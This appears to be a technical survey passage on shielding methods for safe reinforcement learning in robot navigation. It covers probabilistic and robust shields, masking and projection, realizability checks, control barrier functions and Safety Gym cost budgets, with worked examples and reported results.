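A program can start with V = 0 everywhere except in the unsafe states and apply these formulas until the values settle. The values approach the true ones from below, so a program that stops too early underestimates the risk. A sound tool needs a stopping rule that prevents this.

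Take a robot in a cell with lava to the north. If it drives east along the lava, it slips in with probability 0.1. If it drives west, it slides with probability 0.2 onto a narrow ledge where even the best move carries a risk of 0.1. South leads away from the danger. All other outcomes are harmless, so the risks are

east: 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.10,
west: 0.2 · 0.1 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.02,
south: 0.

With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks east and permits west and south. On the ledge, no action meets the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) call such a state dangerous in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, and their shield then permits only the least risky actions. The threshold therefore doesn't hold in every state, but it limits the risk of the decisions that lead to the ledge.

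A shield can act before the policy, by giving it a list of permitted actions to choose from, or after it, by replacing any forbidden action it chooses. Acting after the policy works with any learning algorithm but complicates training. When the shield replaces an action, the training program can penalize the policy for the forbidden action or give it the reward for the replacement action. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the trained policy may still choose forbidden actions under either way of assigning reward, so the shield has to stay on after training.

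### A limit for the whole run

A threshold on each decision doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, as the shortcut along a ledge in the first section showed. Here, even the permitted move west, with its 2% risk, would add up to a 33% risk if the robot kept returning and took it 20 times.

A small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows why this is hard to fix. In robot terms, suppose a robot skids into a left or a right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe exit and a hole, and the robot may fall with a probability of at most 50% over the whole run. A policy can drive into the hole in either corridor if it takes the safe exit in the other, but a policy that drives into the hole in both corridors always falls.

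In the left corridor, the shield cannot distinguish an acceptable policy from the unacceptable one, because they differ only in what the robot would have done on the right. Permitting both holes is unsafe, and forbidding either one blocks an acceptable policy, so no shield of this type can be both safe and maximally permissive.

The paper offers several compromises. An optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the policy has taken, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it. Driving into the left hole adds 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit, but the same is true on the right, so the shield permits both and the robot always falls. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst possible behaviour in the corridor that the robot didn't enter, so it forbids both holes. A "saturated" shield permits one hole and forbids the other, and permitting anything more would make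 it unsafe.

To approach a saturated shield, a program starts with only the safest actions and adds choices one at a time from a log of earlier runs. After each addition, it recalculates the worst probability any permitted policy could produce, and keeps the choice only if that probability stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because a useless choice added early can use up the allowed risk and leave too little for a useful one later.

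The program can also build the shield while the robot operates, as long as it changes the shield only between runs. If it updated the shield during a run, a robot that skidded left could get permission for the left hole, and one that skidded right for the right hole.

The tests include a slippery corridor of 5 by 3 cells, two drone delivery grids and a power management task. The table shows results on the smaller drone grid for a policy trained to make deliveries without regard for safety. Without a shield, this policy crashes with probability 24%. Each table entry gives the crash probability and the share of the policy's choices that the shield permitted. The classical shield permits only the safest actions, and the δ-shield compares each action with the safest one.

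| Limit for the run | Classical shield | δ-shield | Built during operation | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 0.9%, 21% | 1.0%, 22% |
| 5% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% | 5.0%, 26% |
| 20% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 54% | 20%, 66% |

The δ-shield goes from blocking most choices to blocking none, and at the 20% limit it leaves the unsafe policy unchanged. The two new shields keep to every limit while using much of the risk each limit allows. They ran at least 700 checks per second in the tests, which is fast enough for a robot. But they need a record of the run so far. In the slippery corridor at a 10% limit, a version without memory permitted only 2% of a similar policy's choices, compared with 20% with memory.

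The guarantee covers one delivery at a time, so the risk still adds up over many deliveries.

### MiniGridSafe

All these shields need a model, and writing one takes expertise that many reinforcement learning researchers don't have. Pranger and Könighofer address this with MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with a program that writes the model automatically. It extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters.

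The program translates each map into the language of PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in such models. Walls, regions and end states become named formulas. Each action becomes a command with a condition and the probability of each possible outcome, such as moving north or slipping to the side. The researchers' library TempestPy then calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts.

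In the slippery cliff environment, the robot has to reach a goal without touching lava, and the slippery tiles push it north or south with probability 0.1. The property is

Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"],

where F means "eventually" and Pmin asks for the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. In the second environment, a pursuer must not catch the robot:

«agent» Pmin=? [F "AgentCaught"].

The prefix «agent» means that only the robot tries to keep this probability low. The pursuer follows a fixed patrol route in the test, but the model allows it to make the moves that are worst for the robot. The resulting shield is probably more cautious than this route requires, but it would also work against a pursuer that hunts the robot.

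Pranger and Könighofer trained policies five times in each setting and averaged the results. In both environments, the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for an accident. In the pursuit environment, it also receives a small penalty at each step.

| Environment | Threshold | Result during training |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery cliff | 0.01 | high reward early, few falls into lava |
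| Slippery cliff | 0.001 | high reward early, few falls into lava |
| Slippery cliff | no shield | reasonable reward, falls continue throughout |
| Pursuer | 0 | soon reaches the goal and keeps avoiding the pursuer |
| Pursuer | no shield | low reward, number of catches keeps rising |

A few falls still occur with a shield because any threshold above zero permits some risk at every decision. With a threshold of zero, the limit per decision is also the limit for the whole run. If the robot starts in a state where zero risk is achievable, every permitted action leads to another such state, and the pursuer can never catch it. The pursuit result therefore has the stronger guarantee, although pursuit looks like the harder problem.

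The comparison with unshielded training is uneven, because the shield has a complete map with exact slip probabilities, while the unshielded policy has to learn about lava by entering it. The tests show that this knowledge is useful and that the software applies it correctly, but they can't show what happens when the knowledge is wrong, because the program builds both the shield's model and the environment from the same definition.

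### When the probabilities are unknown

A robot does not know a floor's exact slip probabilities in advance. A shield that estimates them from the observed frequency of slips can permit an action that exceeds the risk threshold. Suppose an action has a true risk of 6% and the threshold is 5%. In 100 trials, there is a 44% chance of observing five slips or fewer, and the shield would then permit the action.

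*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval that very likely contains it. The shield calculates risk using the worst values within these intervals. With a chosen confidence (95% in the tests), every policy that obeys the shield has a probability of at most p of violating the safety property over the whole run in the true environment.

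The shield treats p as a risk budget. Before each action, the policy must divide its remaining budget among the possible next states so that the worst-case average stays within that budget. No state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk. In the two-corridor example, the policy starts with 0.5 and might assign 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, which permits the left hole and forbids the right one. The paper can prove that its shield admits every safe policy in the interval model, even though *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no shield can do so, because the policy must set a risk limit for each corridor before it skids.

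The guarantee requires a finite model of everything that matters for safety and enough samples of every action in every state. The designer must also know which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have, because otherwise no number of trials can rule out a transition that hasn't occurred yet.

Even with that knowledge, the intervals shrink slowly. In a model with 1,000 possible transitions and 95% overall confidence, the interval still includes slip probabilities up to about 1.1% after 1,000 trials without a slip, and up to 0.05% after 20,000.

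The test environments are a 15-by-15 grid with bombs, a Pacman maze with one ghost, a slippery version of that maze, and a data-streaming task. The robot in the bomb grid slips 10% of the time and must avoid bombs with probability at least 0.5. A stricter variant requires the robot to reach a medic within ten steps of touching a bomb and stay there for another step, with probability 0.99. In the Pacman tasks, the probability of being caught must be at most 5% in the normal maze and 50% in the slippery one.

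The robust shields met the required probabilities in these tests, while shields based on observed frequencies often missed them when samples were few. In slippery Pacman, when there was too little data, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield existed. Each measurement used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds, which is far too few to confirm a probability of 0.99. The guarantee therefore rests on the proof, and the tests mainly show how much reward the agent loses by being cautious.

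The samples came from a simulator, which can put the robot in any state as often as needed. The Pacman model has 4,624 states, so trying one action 20,000 times in each would take about 92 million moves. A physical robot can't do that, especially in states next to a hazard.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses only a fixed set of recorded runs. It also puts intervals around the probabilities, but its guarantee is weaker. Every permitted action must leave the robot able to reach a target state without entering an unsafe one, with probability at least 1 − θ. In the tests, this guarantee holds with probability at least 90%. The shield doesn't account for risks the robot has already taken, so the limit again applies per decision.

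The guarantee also requires that the researchers know the unsafe states, the target states and all possible transitions, and that every state has an action that meets the threshold. If no action does, the shield permits the one that comes closest and others nearly as good. The formula for the interval width applies to intervals centred on observed frequencies, but Galesloot and colleagues centre theirs on estimates that also include prior assumptions. With little data, these estimates can differ noticeably from the frequencies, and the stated confidence then doesn't strictly follow.

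The experiments tested the shield on randomly generated models, a boat drifting towards a waterfall on a 5-by-5 river, an 8-by-8 frozen lake with holes, and a 7-by-7 Pacman maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. They set θ to 0.01 for Pacman and 0.2 elsewhere. Across 1,000 repetitions per setting, the shield helped most when data was scarce. In Pacman, the average performance of the worst 1% of shielded policies was better than the average for all unshielded policies.

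On the frozen lake, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The shield cannot prevent this, even though its property includes reaching the goal, because a robot can stay forever in states where success is still possible. More data made the shield more permissive, since narrower intervals lower the calculated risk. In some tasks, the shielded version of the original policy then performed worse.

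In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities while the robot explores, rather than from a finished dataset, and compute the shield from the current estimate. They name two difficulties, deciding when to recompute the shield and balancing exploration against safety. Exploration and safety can conflict because the robot must try an action to learn its risk, but the shield may need to block that action.

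ProSh, a method by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, does without a model of the environment. It trains a second network, the backup critic, to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. The policy again has a budget, and if its planned mix of actions would exceed that budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest. For a starting budget x that covers the critic's estimate of the minimum, the guarantee is

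expected total cost ≤ x + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ is the factor by which costs lose weight with each step.

This bounds the average cost over runs, so an individual run can have a much higher cost. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the second term equals 200Δ, so an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, as much as the entire cost limit in four of the six test tasks. Measuring Δ would require knowing the true minimum cost everywhere, which would make the critic unnecessary.

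The six tasks use simulated robots with continuous motion rather than grid worlds, and come from a collection that counts unsafe events. ProSh stayed within the safety limit throughout training in two speed-limit tasks, and after a short initial phase in two tasks about driving in circles. In the two tasks closest to navigation, where a robot drives to a goal around hazards, ProSh was safer than most competing methods. The only method that the paper rates as consistently safe in those two tasks earned almost no reward.

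### What a robot adds

Grid worlds test whether a shield's logic is correct when its finite model is correct. The δ-shield's failures on the drone grid show why this is worth testing. The robust and offline shields also have to estimate the probabilities, but their list of states is still correct. For a robot, someone has to create that list by dividing its surroundings into cells.

Continuous motion makes this division inexact. Suppose the cells are half a metre wide and the robot moves 20 centimetres per step. Whether it enters the next cell depends on its position within the current one, which the model doesn't record, so the same action has no fixed probability of changing cells. Alshiekh and colleagues' approach can handle this if the model allows both staying in the cell and leaving it, since their abstraction may be coarse but must include everything the real system can do. If the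 robot observes something the model rules out, their construction counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

A finer division soon produces too many states. A room of 20 by 20 cells with 16 headings and 5 speeds gives 32,000 states, which TempestPy might be able to handle. Adding one walking person, with 400 possible positions and 8 directions, raises the number to 102 million. TempestPy stores every state individually, and Pranger and Könighofer say this limits it to small models. They list support for larger models and for robot simulators as future work.

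Delay and position error can both make the shield look up the wrong state. A robot driving at one metre per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds travels 30 centimetres, more than half a cell, before its action takes effect. If its position estimate can be off by five centimetres in each direction, then on 36% of the floor the robot could be in more than one cell. A shield could permit only actions that are safe in every cell where the robot might be, but near an obstacle there may be no such action. Action projection and barrier functions avoid the grid by correcting the movement command directly, but they still require the robot's position.

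## Shields tested in continuous navigation tasks

A shield for a grid world can list every state in advance. A robot that can use any speed and turning rate has infinitely many states and actions, so its shield has to compute the set of safe commands while the robot drives. The shield also needs a rule for handling policy commands outside that set.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts these rules into three kinds. As before, A(s) is the set of actions that pass the shield's check in state s. This set usually leaves out some safe actions.

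Replacement discards an unverified action and executes another one from A(s), either a random one or the output of a simple fail-safe controller. Projection executes the verified action closest to the policy's choice a. It solves the optimisation problem

minimise dist(a, â) over all â, subject to â ∈ A(s),

where dist is some measure of distance between actions. Masking lets the policy choose only from A(s) in the first place. With a short list of actions, the program simply deletes the others. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the full range into the verified one. If a command can run from a_min to a_max and the verified range is b_min to b_max, the robot executes

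b_min + (a − a_min) · (b_max − b_min) / (a_max − a_min).

Suppose a robot can turn at up to 1 radian per second in either direction (positive means left), but only turn rates from −0.4 to 0.4 are safe in a narrow corridor. The fail-safe controller drives the robot straight ahead.

| Policy's command | Fail-safe replacement | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | anything from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
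| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Masking changes even the safe command in the second row, which does no harm if the policy was trained with the mask. A bigger drawback is that this form of masking needs a verified range with the same centre as the full range. With an obstacle only on the left, the safe turns might run from −1 to 0.4, but the mask would still allow only −0.4 to 0.4, ruling out the hard right turns that take the robot away from the obstacle.

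### A comparison on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three rules on two tasks, neither of which involves navigation or obstacles. In one, the controller balances a pendulum upright. In the other, a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The team computed the safe set beforehand. From every state in this set, some action keeps the system inside it for any disturbance within the assumed limits.

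They trained policies with five algorithms, ten runs each, and no shielded policy left the safe set. The table shows the drone's average reward (closer to zero is better) over 30 test episodes for three of the algorithms, followed by the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. Masking has no such share because it acts on every step.

| Correction | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
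|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Random replacement | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% |
| Fail-safe replacement | −0.27, 27% | −0.34, 41% | −0.26, 5% |
| Projection | −0.31, 47% | −0.34, 46% | −0.25, 26% |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Without a shield, the violation rate was 94% for continuous PPO, 95% for TD3 and zero for discrete PPO. Unshielded discrete PPO also received more reward than any shielded version in the table, but 30 episodes without a violation don't guarantee that it would stay safe in further episodes.

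Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement works best on average, and they advise against projection unless a suitable set of constraints already exists. The ranking varies a lot, however. Masking came first with TD3 and last among the shields with continuous PPO, where the rewards also varied by about 0.1 between runs. Their practical objection to projection is more convincing than the ranking. Projection puts the action right on the edge of the safe set, so a robot would tend to travel very close to walls and often have very few safe actions left at the next step. A small rounding error can then leave the optimisation problem without a solution.

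How the policy learned from corrections mattered at least as much. With continuous PPO and random replacement, a small penalty for each correction cut the share of corrected steps from 23% to 10%. Training the policy on the replacement action instead, as if it had chosen that action itself, raised the share to 86%.

The team expects the results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complex machine by a simple model plus a disturbance. This is doubtful for navigation, because the drone's safe set never changes, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar building keeps finding new obstacles and has to recompute its safe actions from each sensor reading. Krasowski and colleagues also reviewed 47 studies of reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees. Only two used a wheeled mobile robot outside road traffic, both in simulation.

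### Switching the shield on only where the policy can fail

Checking every action takes computing time, and most of the checks change nothing. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the inputs on which the policy is safe anyway and turn the shield off there. Their method has five steps:

1. The sampling tool ε-ProVe splits the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that contain a violation.
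2. The verifier Marabou checks each probably safe region. If it finds a counterexample, the region moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges neighbouring unsafe regions into larger boxes. There were about 60,000 of them on average in one task, too many to search at every step.
4. A logic solver tries to simplify the description of these boxes.
5. While the robot operates, the shield checks an action only if the current input lies in one of the boxes.

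Merging can only make the boxes too large, which costs time but not safety.

In the first test task, Particle World, a square agent has to reach a target among walls on one of five maps. It receives as input its own position, the target's position, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. It can move in any one of these directions, up to a maximum distance per step. The safety rule forbids steps longer than the free distance in the chosen direction. The second task is mapless navigation with seven lidar beams 30 degrees apart, as in the 2022 Turtlebot study, but here the policy sets a continuous speed and turning rate.

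Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies per task and kept the five best. In Particle World, none of the five had a collision in 100 trials, yet the verifier Marabou found unsafe inputs for all of them. The table gives the range over the five policies in each task. The last two columns compare a run's computing time with that of an unshielded run.

| Task | Share of steps with the shield on | Time, shield always on | Time, shield switched |
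|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

Preparation took about two hours per policy in Particle World, and nearly all of that time was spent running Marabou on a cluster with 160 processors. The fourth step slowed the robot down slightly, so Corsi and colleagues left it out of these timings.

The method clearly saves time, but it's unclear whether a robot needs the saving. The baseline is a network with two small layers that runs almost instantly, so even 40 times its running time may be fast enough. The tasks need only four or five rules, but Corsi and colleagues loaded each shield with 1,000 logical formulas, and they point out that this number determines the absolute overhead.

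One of the five mapless rules, about an obstacle straight ahead, counts an action as a violation if

x₃ − 0.17 < 0.015 · y₀,

where x₃ is the reading of the central beam, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and y₀ is the forward speed that the policy chooses. The right-hand side is the length of the next step, and 0.17 presumably allows for the robot's own size. At a reading of 0.18, the robot may drive at two thirds of full speed at most. The other rules apply the same test to a side beam when the robot turns towards it.

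Corsi and colleagues state that in this task "we cannot guarantee the absolute safety of the agent", since an obstacle may stand between two beams. They promise only that the robot follows the five rules, and even this promise is weakened because they skipped the Marabou step in mapless navigation to save time. They relied on random sampling alone to decide where the shield could be off, so it may be off where the robot needs it. As in the Turtlebot study, they also typically counted a violation only if the wrong action scored higher by a set margin, so even regions that passed the Marabou step may not be entirely safe.

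The shield requires a model of how the robot moves and the current distances to obstacles. Its rules do not include any prediction of where an obstacle will be a moment later.

### Realizable shields

Under the mapless rule, even standing still counts as a violation if the central beam reads less than 0.17, and only reversing would satisfy the rule. When there are several rules, they can easily conflict by accident. "Turn right if an obstacle is close on the left" and "turn left if an obstacle is close on the right" both sound sensible, but in a narrow corridor no action obeys both.

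Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for this before the robot starts. They call a set of rules φ realizable if

for every observation o and every memory h, there is an action a such that φ(a, o, h) holds.

The memory h records what the robot did recently, so that rules can span several steps. As with the shields for finite models, the checking program treats safety as a game, but here the opponent can pick any observation and memory. If the shield has no permitted action for some pair, the designer must change the rules.

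For rules about real numbers and time, no program can decide this question in every case. Kim and colleagues use only rules that can be checked from the part of the next state that the current state and action determine. For example, a robot at position x on a line moves by a, and the rule forbids it from returning to the same region for some number of steps. The shield computes x + a to find the next region, so it never has to work backwards through an unlimited history. This works only if the robot moves exactly as the model predicts and the rule involves a finite number of regions and steps.

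Their simulated robot has 23 lidar readings about 15 degrees apart. In each step it first turns and then drives straight. Let l be one beam's reading, θ the beam's angle from the robot's left-hand side after the turn, W the robot's width and H the distance from the lidar to the robot's front. The rule for driving a distance d forward is

if l · |cos θ| ≤ W/2, then d + H < l · |sin θ|.

The first part checks whether the point the beam hit lies in the robot's path, and the second keeps the robot from reaching it. For example, if the robot is 30 centimetres wide, H = 10 centimetres, and a beam 15 degrees left of straight ahead reads 40 centimetres, then the point is 10 centimetres to the side and 39 centimetres ahead, so the robot may drive just under 29 centimetres. The rule applies to each front beam separately, so a flat wall that shortens several beams at once causes no problem, unlike in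 the Turtlebot queries.

A robot that only avoids collisions can swing back and forth in front of an obstacle. Kim and colleagues add a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place. They divide the actions into cells and store the last few in a queue. This rule can leave the robot with no permitted action, because in a tight corner the stored actions may be the only safe ones. The table shows how many of 500 test runs reached such a state.

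| Length of queue | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The check found that the combination of 100 stored actions and 30 cells is unrealizable, although the last column looks perfect and 500 test runs had not revealed the problem.

Kim and colleagues tested five policies in 500 runs each, using a realizable set of rules. "Expert A" is fully trained. The "blind" policy is the same network without its lidar data, which the shield still receives. Each entry gives the share of runs that reached the target, then the share that ended in a collision.

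| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | With loop rule | Closest safe turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Blind | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

The last column gives results for a form of projection that searches for the safe turning rate nearest to the policy's own. It helps the blind policy most, probably because that policy triggers the shield far more often. Policies trained with a constraint on collisions, but without a shield, still collided in 5% to 9% of runs.

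The blind robot's remaining collisions happened even though its shield had passed the realizability check. The check proves that the shield can always return an action, but that action can be unsafe if the sensor readings are wrong or incomplete. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the lidar did not detect and write that more beams would prevent them, although smaller gaps between beams would remain.

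They also ran a test, again called Particle World, that differs from the single-agent task above: four agents swap sides in an open space while keeping a minimum distance. Without a shield, 35% to 49% of runs ended in a collision. The shield prevented all collisions and raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97%. The agents had never learned to avoid each other, so the improvement is larger than it would be for normally trained agents. The obstacles move in this test, but the shield can observe every agent's position, whereas in the lidar task it receives only current distances.

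Speed is still an open problem, and a shield that responds after the robot has moved can't prevent an unsafe action. The search for the closest safe action has a time limit, after which the shield falls back on any permitted action, but Kim and colleagues do not claim that this works in real time.

### Control barrier functions

Projection needs constraints that a computer can solve many times per second, and control barrier functions are a common way to get them. Write the robot's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command. Choose a function h that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if for every safe state there is a command u with

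∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ∇h is the gradient of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. (The definition also requires that ∇h is not zero on the boundary.) The left side is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets the robot approach the boundary, but ever more slowly. For a robot that drives straight at a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. With α(h) = h, the robot may drive at one metre per second when it is a metre from the margin and at ten centimetres per second when it is ten centimetres away, so it never crosses the margin. The requirement that a suitable u must exist in every safe state plays the same role as realizability.

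The control layer that Marzari and colleagues built in 2025 from a policy's unsafe regions is of this kind. To find the regions, they record the states in which the robot acts unsafely during training and then search the neighbourhood of each one with a sampling tool. The barrier function is

h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d²,

where p is the robot's position, p_obs is the position of an obstacle that the sensors have detected, and d is a safe distance. This distance is at least a fixed threshold based on the sensor's precision, and the listed regions can increase it. If the policy's speed and turning rate violate the barrier condition, the program adds the smallest correction that satisfies it.

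The layer was tested in simulation on a Turtlebot 3 among stationary obstacles and on a drone boat subject to drift, sensor noise and outside disturbances. The policies were trained with three algorithms and 15 random starting points. With the layer, every type of policy had fewer collisions in 100 test runs, down to zero, and reached the target more often. Success rose partly because some policies had learned to stand still to avoid collisions, and the layer's corrections got them moving again.

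The team then moved the three best policies of one type to a physical Turtlebot 3. Over ten runs, the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%, and the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero. This is one of the few hardware tests of a shield for a lidar policy. The effect is large, but ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%.

The evidence that the layer works in practice is stronger than the argument that it guarantees safety. Under the Turtlebot's equations of motion, turning on the spot doesn't change its position, but the constraint in the correction problem treats a turn as sideways movement. If an obstacle is 30 centimetres ahead and 20 centimetres to the left, a right turn at one radian per second counts as much as driving 0.67 metres per second slower, although turning doesn't move the robot away from the obstacle. The safe distance d also depends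 on the robot's position, but the gradient treats it as constant. The list of unsafe regions comes from sampling, so it may be incomplete. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues accordingly class the method as probabilistic.

The tests also don't include a barrier function with only the fixed threshold. That would already keep the robot away from every obstacle it detects, so it is unclear how much the list of unsafe regions contributes. Both versions need the robot's position and heading and the position of each obstacle. The method assumes stationary obstacles, and the team leaves moving ones to future work.

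### Moving obstacles and traffic rules

The shield's task is much harder when a person may walk in any direction. A robot that drives at 0.5 metres per second, reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1.2 seconds and 35 centimetres to stop. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, so the robot has to detect the person from 2.15 metres away, more than twice the range of the Turtlebot policy's beams. Even if the robot stops in time, the person can still walk into it.

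Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the property for this reason. Under what they call legal or passive safety, an unavoidable collision that someone else causes doesn't count against the robot. The shield then needs limits on how others can move, such as a top speed. They also note that moving obstacles make it hard to find a barrier function, or a safe set in which a planned path can end.

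On roads, the law supplies some of these limits. Of the 47 studies in their review, 18 deal with driving, and six of those use masking. Krasowski and co-workers wrote two of these six, both tested in detailed simulators. But most properties in the reviewed work only require a system to stay stable or to reach a goal without hitting anything. Traffic rules also say what must happen when, which calls for temporal logic. With G for "always", a rule about traffic lights could be

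G (red → not crossing the stop line).

This rule is unrealizable if the light can change without warning. A car at 50 kilometres per hour that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 19 metres to stop, so if the light turns red when the car is ten metres from the line, no action obeys the rule. The amber phase solves the problem only if the shield is given its duration. The shield also needs the positions, speeds and lanes of vehicles ahead or alongside, and a bound on how hard they can brake or swerve.

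Ships add the difficulty that stopping is rarely a way out. The international collision regulations require two power-driven vessels that meet head-on to turn to starboard, that is, to the right. With F for "eventually", here within τ seconds, a shield could enforce

G (head-on encounter → F≤τ turn to starboard).

To apply the rule, the shield must classify the encounter from the other ship's position and course. A third ship to starboard can make the required turn dangerous, so the rules also need priorities. The shield must include an assumption about how the other ship will move, since its captain may not turn at all.

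### Shields that learn how the system behaves

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, address the same question for aircraft. In their version of collision avoidance, either the other aircraft follows the avoidance system's advice or the shield must treat it as an adversary. The shield starts by assuming the other aircraft is an adversary and becomes more permissive if observations show that it is cooperating.

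The method extends the KeYmaera X proofs for the braking rule for two cars. An expert proves once that a rule is safe for all values of some unknown quantities within given bounds. While the system runs, it measures those quantities and narrows the bounds, and the proof still applies.

Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. Let θ_low be a lower bound on θ, φ_high an upper bound on φ, and B the strongest braking command. A train at position x with speed v is safe if

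x + v² / (2 · (θ_low · B − φ_high)) ≤ e.

At 20 metres per second with B = 1, the bounds θ_low = 0.7 and φ_high = 0.1 require a distance of 333 metres to the stopping point. If measurements tighten the bounds to θ_low = 0.95 and φ_high = 0.02, the required distance falls to 215 metres.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues give the system a total budget ε for such errors, and each update uses part of it. For example, if each measurement has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1, the average of 25 measurements plus 0.062 is an upper bound that fails with probability 0.001. Once the budget is used up, the system keeps operating with its existing bounds. The whole run is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts. If every training episode gets a new budget, the risks add up, so 10,000 episodes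 with a budget of 0.00001 each have a total risk of up to 10%.

The policy can learn when to spend the budget, but it chooses which measured values to use before observing them. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable ones, and the stated probability would be wrong.

All four case studies are simulations. One is a small navigation task in which a robot must cross a river at night. It can see the bridge only from close by with its lamp on, and it learned to look for the bridge first. No shielded system crashed in any study. The unshielded systems reached unsafe states during training, and they still did so afterwards in all but one environment. Shields with fixed bounds led to worse policies in every study.

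For a wheeled robot, the unknown quantities could be the slope of the floor or the grip of the tyres. The designer still has to supply the form of the equations and the distribution of the sensor noise. In the example above, a sensor that always reads 0.1 too low would make the upper bound wrong, and averaging more measurements would not reveal the error. The shield also needs the obstacle's position, or a proven way to bound it, and the proof has to cover every way the obstacle may move.

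## Test environments that count collisions

All the proofs and shields so far depend on a model that somebody has to write. The alternative is to let a policy drive many times and count the failures. The count includes failures caused by anything in the simulator or the room, even if nobody thought to write a property about it.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is an influential early environment of this kind. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding circular danger zones on the floor ("hazards"), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects ("gremlins"). The layout changes at random before every run, so a policy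 can't memorise a route.

The default sensor is a simplified lidar. For each kind of object, the program records every object of that kind in a ring of directions around the robot. A pillar therefore can't hide a hazard behind it, and the robot detects circles on the floor that a real laser beam would pass over.

The environment returns a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Runs last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set a cost budget of 25, or 2.5% of the steps. The cost measures time in contact rather than the number of accidents, so 25 steps inside one hazard count the same as 25 one-step touches. Some contacts add no cost, such as hitting the vase in the easier version of the goal task.

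### Cost budgets

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward for the task separate from the cost of unsafe events. It looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose average cost stays within a budget d:

maximise E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d,

where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over runs. Lagrangian methods train on r_t − λ · c_t and adjust the weight λ along the way, raising it while the average cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise. Ray and colleagues prefer this to a fixed penalty because a designer can't tell in advance which penalty leads to the required level of safety.

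The budget limits only the average, so it permits individual collisions, including bad ones. With d = 25, a robot may touch something for 25 steps in every run, or complete 24 runs without contact and spend 625 steps of the next one touching obstacles. If each run instead ends at the first collision, and that collision has a cost of 1, the average cost equals the collision probability, so a budget of 0.01 permits a crash in one run out of a hundred. A budget of zero would rule out collisions, since costs are never negative, but the training program only estimates the average from a limited number of runs and can't confirm that the true average is zero.

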